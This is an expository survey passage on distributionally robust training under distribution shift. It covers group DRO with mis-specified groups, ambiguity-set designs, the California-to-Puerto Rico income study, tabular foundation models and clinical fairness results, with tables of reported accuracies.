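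| Cue | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S=0$ | 50% | 0% |
| $S=1$ | 100% | 50% |

Suppose the cue $S$ is 1 in half of each group, and group DRO gives group 1 weight $w$. The share of examples with $Y=1$ is then $w/2$ when $S=0$ and $(1+w)/2$ when $S=1$. The difference is one half for every $w$, so no mixture of the groups makes the cue uninformative. Raising the weight of group 2 adds examples with $S=1, Y=0$, which weaken the link between cue and label, but it also adds examples with $S=0$, all of which have $Y=0$ and strengthen that link.

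Zhou and colleagues built the same conflict into CelebA. In one group, all the men had dark hair and half the women were blond, while in the other, all the women had dark hair and half the men were blond. They also made conflicting groups for MultiNLI. A third test used about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. It grouped them by the dialect that an automatic classifier had assigned, as a developer might well do. In every case, they measured worst-group accuracy on the correct groups.

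Their alternative adjusts the weights inside each group too. If the training set has $N$ examples and group $g$ has $n_g$, the adversary first chooses the weights of the groups, then gives each example in group $g$ a share $q$ of that group's weight, where

$$\frac{1}{N} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta n_g}.$$

The upper limit is the CVaR cap, applied within a group. The lower limit stops the adversary from ignoring any example and reduces the fraction of a large group that gets the maximum weight. For CelebA, Zhou and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives the maximum weight to about 3.4 percent of the larger group and 7.1 percent of the smaller one. Blond men make up 2.7 percent of the smaller group, so the adversary can give all of them the maximum weight.

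The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. For group DRO it shows the better of two algorithms.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, wrong groups | Weights within groups, wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 88.2 | 46.0 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 48.4 |

With the wrong groups, group DRO lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary training. The finer weights recovered much of it but lowered average accuracy from about 96 to 89 percent on CelebA and from about 79 to 72 percent on the tweets. Zhou and colleagues still used the correct groups to choose settings on the validation data, which a developer who did not know the cue could not have done.

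Groups can also be too narrow. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) tested worst-case training on top of large pretrained image models and found that its success depended on how fine the groups were and whether they were relevant to the task. In one setting, accuracy was 52.5 percent with groups based on cell line and 42.3 percent with groups based on laboratory plate.

No choice of group weights can make up for a group that is missing from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2 to 27.6 percent when the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

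### A minority group that changes in deployment

Even with the correct groups, group DRO does not cover changes within a group, which is risky when a group has only 56 photographs. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, put a Wasserstein ball around each group:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_g w_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g\Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

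The group weights $w_g$ work as in group DRO, but each group's distribution $Q_g$ can differ from its training distribution $P_g$. $W_\infty$ limits how far any single example can move, unlike the Wasserstein distance described earlier. Small groups get a larger radius, so on Waterbirds an example from the smallest group can move about eight times as far as one from the largest.

Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features that enter the last layer, not between pixels, and they do not let an example change its label. Let $z(x)$ be an input's features and $h$ the last layer. The training objective is then

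$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(X)\rVert \le \varepsilon_g} \ell\big(h(z'), Y\big)\Big].$$

This is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the set, because some of the feature values $z'$ may not correspond to any real input. Each training step picks a random group and an example from it, then moves the example's features in the direction that raises the loss. If the features move farther than $\varepsilon_g$, the algorithm pulls them back to that distance. It then updates the group weights and the model much as group DRO does. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size also depends on $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, but it can change only how much weight a group gets, not what the model learns from the examples in it.

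To test the method, the researchers changed the smallest group between training and testing in three datasets. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, blond men wore no glasses in training and glasses in testing. In CMNIST, a dataset of colored digits whose color predicts the label in training, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees.

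They compared their method with group DRO and three others. LISA blends pairs of training examples, PDE starts with balanced data and gradually adds the rest, and the third, a version of last-layer retraining, reuses the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the original data and then after the shift.

| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 / 65.9 | 90.6 / 91.7 | 89.3 / 59.8 |
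| LISA | 73.3 / 42.9 | 89.2 / 79.1 | 89.3 / 60.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.8 / 28.0 | 90.2 / 89.2 | 80.7 / 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 / 65.3 | 90.3 / 84.4 | 91.0 / 56.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 73.6 / 71.8 | 90.8 / 93.7 | 90.4 / 72.1 |

The clearest differences are on CelebA. PDE scored highest on the original data but fell 34.7 points, and group DRO fell 29.5. The hierarchical set fell 18.3, which left it 12 points ahead of group DRO. On CMNIST, group DRO's results varied so much between runs that the 6-point gap is uncertain.

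On Waterbirds, group DRO and the hierarchical set both seemed to improve after the shift. Jo and colleagues attribute this to three landbird species that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1 percent before the shift and the hierarchical set scored 95.1 percent, so both did worse after it, as expected.

The ball around each group is generic, and the developer cannot learn from the training data that blond men will wear glasses. The ball covers this shift only if glasses move the network's features a short enough distance, and the developer cannot measure that distance without photographs of blond men wearing glasses.

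### Newer methods and stronger pretrained models

Another extension changes the model as well as the objective. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give each of $m$ groups its own last layer, or expert, on top of shared features. If $R_{ij}$ is the loss of expert $i$ on group $j$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^m R_{ii} \;+\; \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}.$$

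The sum trains each expert on its own group, and the maximum penalizes the worst pairing of any expert with any group. In deployment, where the group is unknown, the model averages the experts' outputs or uses a small extra network to weight them. Jeong and colleagues describe the method as using a larger ambiguity set, but all $m^2$ losses are computed on the same $m$ training distributions, so it does not defend against any new kind of input. It only trains more last layers to handle the existing groups.

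Averaged over eight datasets, the multi-expert model's worst-group accuracy was 69.5 percent, or 70.0 with the extra network. LISA scored 69.3, reweighting 68.7, group DRO 67.4 and ordinary training 57.6. The researchers also added several last layers to standard group DRO to test whether the layers helped by themselves, and its score rose by only 0.4 points. Most of the 2.1-point gain over group DRO therefore came from the new objective. No method scored highest on every dataset. Last-layer retraining led on Waterbirds with 91.0 percent but scored only 23.7 on NICO++, another image dataset, where ordinary training scored 37.6.

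*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines the worst-group loss with a penalty on last-layer weights that rely on features separating the backgrounds. It reports worst-group accuracy of 91.2 percent on Waterbirds and 91.4 percent on CelebA, compared with 78.6 and 89.0 percent for group DRO. But Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4 percent for group DRO on Waterbirds in 2019, so most of the 12.6-point gain there may reflect a weak rerun of the older method. Differences in tuning and setup can be as large as the gains credited to new methods. Results for ordinary training vary even more, with worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 39.2 percent in one of Jeong and colleagues' experiments and 79.7 percent in Idrissi and colleagues' tests.

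The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the training method. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNeXt Large, an image network pretrained on photographs in about 22,000 categories, and retrained only its last layer on balanced bird photographs. It reached 94.0 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, higher than group DRO had reached with an older network. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer raised this only to 94.3 percent. Many of the bird species were already categories in the pretraining data, and the researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of how well a method learns features. On CelebA, training the features raised the best score more, from 88.3 to 92.2 percent.

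Pretraining also changes the comparison when the deployment data come from new places. On Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a new hospital, Jeong and colleagues list an accuracy of 70.8 percent for ordinary training from scratch and 84.2 percent for ordinary training from a pretrained network. Group DRO scored 68.4 percent and the multi-expert model 87.8 percent. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the multi-expert model scored 31.5 on a measure that counts every species equally, only slightly more than the 31.0 for pretrained ordinary training.

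A large pretrained model can still rely on backgrounds. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, can classify photographs without task-specific training. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5 percent. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a version of CLIP with a ConvNeXt network reached 88.9 percent after the researchers retrained its last layer with more weight on examples the model got wrong. The paper's own method, which removes background information from CLIP's features, did better. It worked almost as well when the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, which leaves group DRO with no examples of those groups to reweight.

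## Census records from another state and other natural shifts

Researchers designed the shift between training and testing in Waterbirds, but the income differences that Liu and colleagues measured between California and Puerto Rico arose naturally. Liu, Wang and colleagues expanded this study of natural shifts in *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, first posted in 2023 and last revised in August 2025. They compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, using eight tabular datasets and 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions. Concept shift was the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

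The 2023 version compared 22 algorithms on five datasets in more than 86,000 configurations. The details of individual shifts given here come from that version.

### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues trained an income model on 20,000 Californian records with nine features, such as education, occupation and working hours. They used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. When they applied the model to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell from 81.7 to 71.4 percent.

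They split the drop into parts with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on people with features $x$ in the training data, and $R_T(x)$ its average loss on people with the same features in deployment. The two are comparable only if both places have such people. The method therefore uses a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to features that are common in both:

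$$s(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x)\,t(x)}{p(x)+t(x)}.$$

The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_T-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_T]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

The first term is large when people for whom the model already predicted poorly become more common. The middle term measures the effect of changes in how people's outcomes relate to their features, with the mix of people held fixed. The last term is large when deployment brings in kinds of people that the training data rarely or never contained.

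Suppose that young people make up 80 percent of the training data and 20 percent of the deployment data. From training to deployment, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on young people and from 0.3 to 0.4 on older people. The average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.36. On the shared distribution, which is half young and half old, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Concept shift therefore accounts for 0.10 of the 0.22 increase, and each of the two covariate terms accounts for 0.06.

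A developer doesn't know $p$ and $t$, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell from the features whether a record comes from training or deployment, and they compute the weights from its output. Records that the classifier confidently places in the right dataset get little weight, because similar people are rare in the other dataset. The method needs some labelled deployment records, so a developer can use it to diagnose a drop but not to predict one.

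The method attributed 89 percent of the Puerto Rican drop, or about 9 points, to concept shift. The remedy depends on the cause. In slides for a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong describes two employment models with too many young people in their training data. One model's data included some older people, and much of its drop came from the first term, which reweighting can address. The other model's data included nobody over 25. Its drop came from the last term, so it needed new records.

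### What reweighting can do about concept shift

Reweighting by features alone doesn't account for concept shift. If 70 percent of Californian managers with certain features earn more than 50,000 dollars, counting everyone in that group three times leaves the share at 70 percent. An adversary that reweights records by income as well as features can change that share, but the Californian data don't show whether it should rise or fall.

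Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of managers in Puerto Rico are high earners. The model predicts the probability that a manager is a high earner, with squared error as the loss. If the adversary can multiply the weight of any manager in the training data by up to 7/3, it can move the share of high earners anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Worst-case training then predicts 0.5, because a higher prediction would increase the loss when the share is 30 percent, and a lower one would increase it when the share is 100 percent.

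| Training | Prediction | Loss in California | Loss in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on Californian data | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Worst-case, on Californian data | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary, on Puerto Rican data | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

In this example, the ambiguity set contains Puerto Rico, and worst-case training reduces the loss there. But it does so by hedging with a prediction of 0.5, which cannot separate high earners from low ones. Finding the right prediction, 0.3, would require data from Puerto Rico or other knowledge about it. If every Californian with certain features is a high earner, reweighting can't even produce the hedge, because there is no low earner with those features to give weight to.

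### Adding a feature or collecting labels

Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose outcomes differed most between the two places. They fitted an income model to each place, concentrating on the kinds of people found in both. Then they fitted a small decision tree to predict where the models disagreed. For XGBoost, the tree identified college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 50 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

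Such jobs typically require communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The researchers therefore added each person's English proficiency, which was in the census database but had been left out of the dataset. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The accuracies charted in the conference paper imply slightly different drops, 9.6 points without the feature (81.4 to 71.8 percent) and 1.8 points with it (81.5 to 79.7 percent), but this doesn't change the conclusion.

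The improvement makes sense if English proficiency, $c$, was a hidden part of the relation between features and income:

$$P(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x).$$

If people with the same $x$ and $c$ have the same chance of a high income in both places, $P(y \mid x)$ changes only because the mix of $c$ changes. Once the developer records $c$, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. California has enough variety in English proficiency for the model to learn from.

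The result doesn't prove that language causes the difference in incomes. Californians with limited English may earn less for other reasons, and the model could then predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico that happen to fit its weaker economy. The feature didn't significantly improve the Californian model's predictions in South Dakota. It also raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so a developer who tested the model only there would have had little reason to add the feature.

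Collecting data from the new place helped too. The researchers added 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data for five types of model. Records from the group that the tree had picked out improved accuracy more than records chosen at random. The researchers warn that such targeted data collection may raise ethical and privacy concerns for marginalized groups.

### How common concept shift is

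The 2023 version examined seven shifts closely. The first six in the table are natural, and the researchers built the last by changing the mix of ages within California. The final column shows the share of variation in deployment accuracy, across all algorithms and settings, that is explained by a straight-line fit to accuracy in the original place.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | Variation explained |
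|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
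| Income in California, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

The same version also examined 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87 percent of them, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop.

Concept shift also makes it harder to choose a model. When the drop came mostly from covariate shift, models that did well in the original place usually did well in the new one. In the five shifts dominated by concept shift, accuracy in the original place was much less predictive of accuracy in the new one. A developer could pick the best of 200 settings on Californian validation data and still get a mediocre model for Puerto Rico.

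Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks and tested them on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. These models made only slightly more errors than the best model for the smaller group would have. This suggests that the relation between features and outcomes was much the same across groups, so methods that did well on these datasets had hardly been tested on concept shift.

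### Model type and tuning against the ambiguity set

The 2023 comparison included CVaR and chi-square training, DORO's versions of both, and group DRO. As a family, these methods were competitive on the shifts to Hawaii, to Bogotá and to older people, but did poorly on the other four. Methods that balance the data did not clearly improve on plain XGBoost.

This comparison is partly unfair to worst-case training. The researchers used small neural networks for the worst-case methods but XGBoost for the balancing methods, because tree models generally do better on tables. A gap between the two groups of methods may reflect the type of model rather than the training objective. Tree models had competitive accuracy in the new place in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy dropped at least as much as that of other models, so they may simply have fit the original data better.

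Namkoong's slides address the unfairness with an analysis of 10,000 models trained with worst-case methods. The analysis separates the effects of the model type (trees, linear models or neural networks), the ambiguity set, the kind of shift and how settings were chosen. Model type mattered most, and trees performed far better than the others. The effect of the ambiguity set depended on the outcome being predicted. Worst-case training was unreliable even when the researchers measured accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what the training is meant to improve.

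The worst distributions in these sets did not resemble any real state. The researchers took the worst-case reweighting from a KL ball and trained two kinds of tree model on it. On the health insurance task, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but accuracy across the states in general fell a lot. An adversary that can reweight records freely may produce combinations of people and outcomes that occur nowhere, and training on those combinations then lowers accuracy in real places.

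Information about deployment helped more. In the 2023 version, three ways of choosing settings with Californian data, including one that maximized accuracy in the worst group, gave similar results in Puerto Rico. Choosing settings with Puerto Rican data instead markedly improved both the worst-case methods and the tree models. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small validation set from the new place can improve performance. This fits the earlier result that training data alone cannot determine the radius of an ambiguity set, which is one of these settings.

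### New schools, hospitals and regions

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. With tree models tuned on each task, accuracy under the shift fell by 34.5 points for predicting whether students at new schools would answer the next question correctly, 14.5 points for health insurance coverage when disability status changed, 6.1 points for sepsis when patients' length of stay changed, and 1.3 points for income in a new region of the US. Puerto Rico, with its 10.3-point drop, therefore appears to be an unusually hard case of a move between places, although the two studies used different income thresholds and sets of places.

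No method consistently beat the baselines, which were XGBoost, two other tree models and a plain neural network. Robust methods could reduce the drop in accuracy under the shift, but this lowered accuracy on the original distribution. A smaller drop does not always mean better accuracy after the shift. If one hypothetical model falls from 80 to 70 percent and another from 72 to 70, the second has the smaller drop, but both are equally accurate after the shift.

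Gardner and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it. Accuracy before the shift and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99 percent of the variation. These results come from pooling 15 tasks, and a task that is easy before a shift will often be easy after it. Liu and colleagues, whose Puerto Rico result seems to contradict these findings, instead compared models on a single shift, which is the comparison a developer has to make.

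Results on image benchmarks are similar. The earlier finding that no algorithm significantly outperformed carefully implemented ordinary training comes from DomainBed, which trains models on several image domains, such as photographs and drawings, and tests them on a domain left out of training. WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in practice, includes Camelyon17, the cancer images from a new hospital on which group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training from scratch. WILDS also includes CivilComments, where every test group appears in the training data. Group DRO clearly beat ordinary training on the worst group in Idrissi and colleagues' tests on that dataset.

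These results are consistent with the ambiguity set, which contains only mixtures of the training domains. A new hospital with different scanners is not a mixture of the old ones. Other methods designed for new domains also struggle. On satellite images from WILDS, Cai and colleagues found that one such method, which tries to make features from different domains look alike, did no better than ordinary training.

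Some later work on tabular data tries to make the model itself more robust. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites evidence that ensembles, which combine several models, handle distribution shift better. It also discusses the case for splitting data by time, so that developers choose a model by testing it on newer records than it was trained on. If the next shift resembles the last, this gives developers some of the information about deployment that was so useful for Puerto Rico.

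### Sets built for the expected shift

The strong negative results mostly concern generic sets, often chosen for mathematical convenience. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) gives three requirements for a good set. The set should include a broad range of distributions, including ones with inputs absent from the data. It should also exclude distributions inconsistent with the training distribution, and it should leave a problem that a computer can solve. The paper argues that common relaxations of Wasserstein balls fail the second requirement because they include many invalid distributions, which makes the trained model too cautious.

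A developer who knows something about the shift can exclude many of these distributions. Namkoong says that worst-case methods are useful when a short description captures the real shift, such as a change in the mix of demographic groups. In his slides, he proposes building the set of distributions from observed shifts. In one case, the researchers trained income models on people under 25, planned to use them on older people, and let the adversary change only the features that differed most between age groups. In another, they found that the relation between income and public health insurance changed most between Nebraska and Louisiana, so they let the adversary change the outcome together with selected features, starting with income.

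Performance varied a lot with the features selected, so a designed set can hurt if the designer picks the wrong ones. The designer also needs data from the new place or from a similar earlier shift. But someone with labelled records from Louisiana could use them to tune or retrain the model instead. A designed set makes most sense when past shifts are well documented and the next one hasn't happened yet.

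*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, the commentary that sets separate limits on covariate and concept shift, describes such a situation. A large American online retailer wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Because that outcome takes a year to observe, the retailer trained its September 2013 model on customers who had joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012, it had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, while its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20 percent.

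The promotion attracted different customers and reversed one of the relations the model had learned. Large discounts sent by email had predicted that a customer would leave, but now predicted that the customer would stay. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* reports that the area under the curve fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost. Switching from the neural network to XGBoost would have recovered only about 0.01.

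The commentary reports that worst-case training with its two-part set improved predictions of customer churn and of patient mortality. The retailer had a clear reason to use two limits, because it knew it had changed its promotions and could have expected both new customers and new behavior. But knowing that some relation may change doesn't reveal which one. A limit wide enough to allow the discount signal to reverse may also allow reliable signals to reverse, and the model then relies less on all of them.

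### Tabular foundation models

The newest models for tables are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are trained in advance on many other datasets. To predict an outcome for a new record, the model compares it with labelled records that a developer supplies. It gives each labelled record an attention weight, and the probability of an outcome is the total weight on records with that outcome.

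Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) show in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* that this design can fail small groups. In their simulation, two large groups each made up 45 percent of the training data and two small groups 5 percent each, while all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66 percent across the groups but was only about 31 percent in the worst one. When predicting for a record from a large group, the model typically placed 97 percent of its attention on records from that group. For a small group the figure was only 23 percent, so the model based those predictions mostly on records from other groups.

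Their remedy applies group DRO to inferred groups. It sorts the training records by outcome, then clusters each set using TabPFN's internal representation of the records. Worst-case training then adjusts a small network that controls attention and has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016 percent of the model. In the simulation, records from small groups typically gave 23 percent of their attention to their own group before this training and 56 percent after it. For large groups, the share fell from 97 to 64 percent.

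Kim and colleagues report substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the original TabPFN on five tabular benchmarks. They also report improvements on census income data and with four other foundation models. Mean accuracy across groups stayed competitive, but this mean counts every group equally, so it can stay the same even if predictions get worse for the large groups, which supplied 90 percent of the training data in the simulation.

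The comparison suggests that worst-case training can still improve a strong pretrained model when the shift is a change in group sizes. The method also avoids a weakness of DORO because it uses no true group labels for training or for choosing settings. However, its guessed groups cover only mixtures of people already in the data.

A second version draws several subsets from the training data, uses TabPFN to estimate the relation between features and outcomes in each, and lets the adversary mix these relations and move the inputs a limited distance. The resulting set of distributions includes concept shifts, but only those that some mixture of the estimated relations can reproduce. It may therefore exclude the relation that holds in Puerto Rico if no part of the Californian data shows a similar one.

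## Patients in small groups: who gains and who pays

Hospitals record their patients' age and sex, and often their race, so the developer of a clinical model can define groups that the operator of a speech recognizer cannot. The mix of these groups also differs between hospitals and changes over time. Both facts favor group DRO, whose ambiguity set contains every mix of these groups. Yet clinical tests have found few gains from it, and those gains have come with worse predictions for some patients.

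### Five predictions from hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used records of 212,140 inpatients at Stanford and 51,819 patients in two intensive-care databases. For the Stanford patients, they predicted at admission who would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. For the intensive-care patients, they predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They ran the comparison separately with patients grouped by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

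The baseline was an ordinary model trained on everyone. The alternatives included a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, settings chosen by worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. One was the standard algorithm, two adjusted for group size, one adjusted for how common the outcome was in each group, and one gave more weight to groups with a low area under the curve (AUC) instead of a high loss.

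The alternatives rarely beat the baseline, either overall or in any group. In predicting deaths at Stanford, group DRO improved only calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. For patients aged 75 to 90, the average error in predicted risk fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 percentage points. But when the groups were age bands, younger patients' loss and calibration error rose and their AUC fell, by amounts that depended heavily on the version of group DRO. No method improved predictions of readmission, and the baseline did best in intensive care. In predicting long stays, some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss.

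Simpler methods did slightly better. Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that such variants of ordinary training typically outperform group DRO.

A different mix of patients would not have given group DRO an advantage, because a model whose loss is at least as low as another's in every group also has at least as low a loss under every mixture of those groups. A more likely explanation is that the model could fit one group well without fitting another worse. In Waterbirds, an ordinary model does well on large groups by relying on a cue that fails on small ones. Men and women in hospital records need not present this trade-off, and these models could use age and sex as inputs.

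The comparison may still understate what group DRO can do. The researchers chose network size, learning rate and one form of regularization for the ordinary model, then reused them for group DRO. On the image datasets, group DRO had needed different regularization. Some groups were also so small that the tests could have missed modest gains. Pfohl and colleagues add that the methods might help more with smaller datasets or more extreme imbalances.

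### High risk and poor service

Loss is a poor guide to which patients a model serves badly. At Stanford, 0.6 percent of patients aged 30 to 45 died in hospital, compared with 4.1 percent of those aged 75 to 90. A model that predicted only each group's death rate would have a logarithmic loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Group DRO would therefore give more weight to the older group, even though the model couldn't distinguish between individual patients in either. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.73 both for the oldest patients and for those aged 18 to 30, although deaths were six times as common among the oldest. The version of group DRO that adjusted for the outcome's frequency reduced performance the least for younger patients.

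The same problem arises when patients have had different tests, because it is harder to make accurate predictions for patients with fewer results. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by the tests they had and subtract an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss before looking for the worst group. Each group has its own network for processing its test results. These networks feed a shared final layer, so training on one group can improve predictions for another even if the two have no test in common.

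The results were mixed. In predicting cardiovascular disease among 17,005 American adults, the new method had a worst-group loss of 0.548. Group DRO did better, at 0.523, using only the features that everyone had. When each group had entirely different features, the new method had the lowest loss, 0.590, against 0.622 for the best competitor. On 128,680 breast-exam records, its worst-group loss was 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for three earlier methods designed for patients with different tests. Its worst-group accuracy was 62.2 percent, slightly below the 64.5 percent of the best earlier method. The earlier methods were about as accurate but far too confident when they were wrong.

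The method did worse than its competitors on a dataset of 920 heart patients from four hospitals when the hospitals shared no features. Konti and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the estimates for the smallest hospitals were unreliable. The Swiss hospital had 123 patients, and a safety margin for uncertainty lowered its estimated achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. Such a low estimate makes a group seem to have a lot of room for improvement, so training can give it too much weight.

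### What a higher worst-group accuracy can hide

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets by training more than 10,000 models. The methods helped with spurious cues and rare classes. They helped little when some kinds of people were simply less common in the training data, which fits the hospital results. They helped hardly at all when a kind of person was missing from the training data.

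In the most realistic setting, the researchers withheld all group labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on the medical datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 74.7 |
| CXRMultisite (pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals) | 50.1 | 59.2 |
| MIMICNotes (deaths, from clinical notes) | 80.4 | 83.7 |
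| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 64.5 |

CheXpert accounts for more than half of the average gain. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They call this pattern alarming for medical diagnosis and give CheXpert as an example. A class's precision is the share of patients given that label who belong in the class, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes.

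A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. The CheXpert task is to decide whether an X-ray shows any disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are healthy.

| | Cautious model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Ill patients wrongly cleared | 20 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 40% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 92% | 75% |
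| Cleared patients who are healthy | 67% | 25% |

The balanced model has much higher worst-class accuracy, but it clears 225 ill patients instead of 20. Whether it is safer depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm may lead only to a second look by a radiologist, while an ill patient whom the model clears may go untreated.

According to the appendix of *Change is Hard*, choosing models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points on average compared with the best possible choice, and by 30.9 points on CheXpert. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 2.4 points on average and required no group labels. The paper also describes a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, but it reports that this error fell as worst-group accuracy rose, which would be an improvement in both.

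### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital can change the patients and images within each group, and group DRO does not cover such changes. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether improvements for patient groups persist after such a move. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training, group DRO and four other methods, and tested them on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

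The researchers measured underdiagnosis, or how often a model missed a disease or called an ill patient healthy. In Boston, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and some other methods could close this gap with little change in overall AUC, but other measures got worse. When the task was to identify healthy patients, models with smaller underdiagnosis gaps between age groups had larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85).

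The smaller gaps often did not carry over to the other hospitals. The correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, and weakly positive for three. It ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race. Overall AUC carried over much more reliably, so a model could perform as well overall as a hospital expected and still have an unexpected gap between groups.

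The gap at the new hospital depends on how much the move hurts each group. If $\Delta_g$ is the change in group $g$'s error rate, then

$$\text{gap at the new hospital} \;=\; \text{gap at the old hospital} + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

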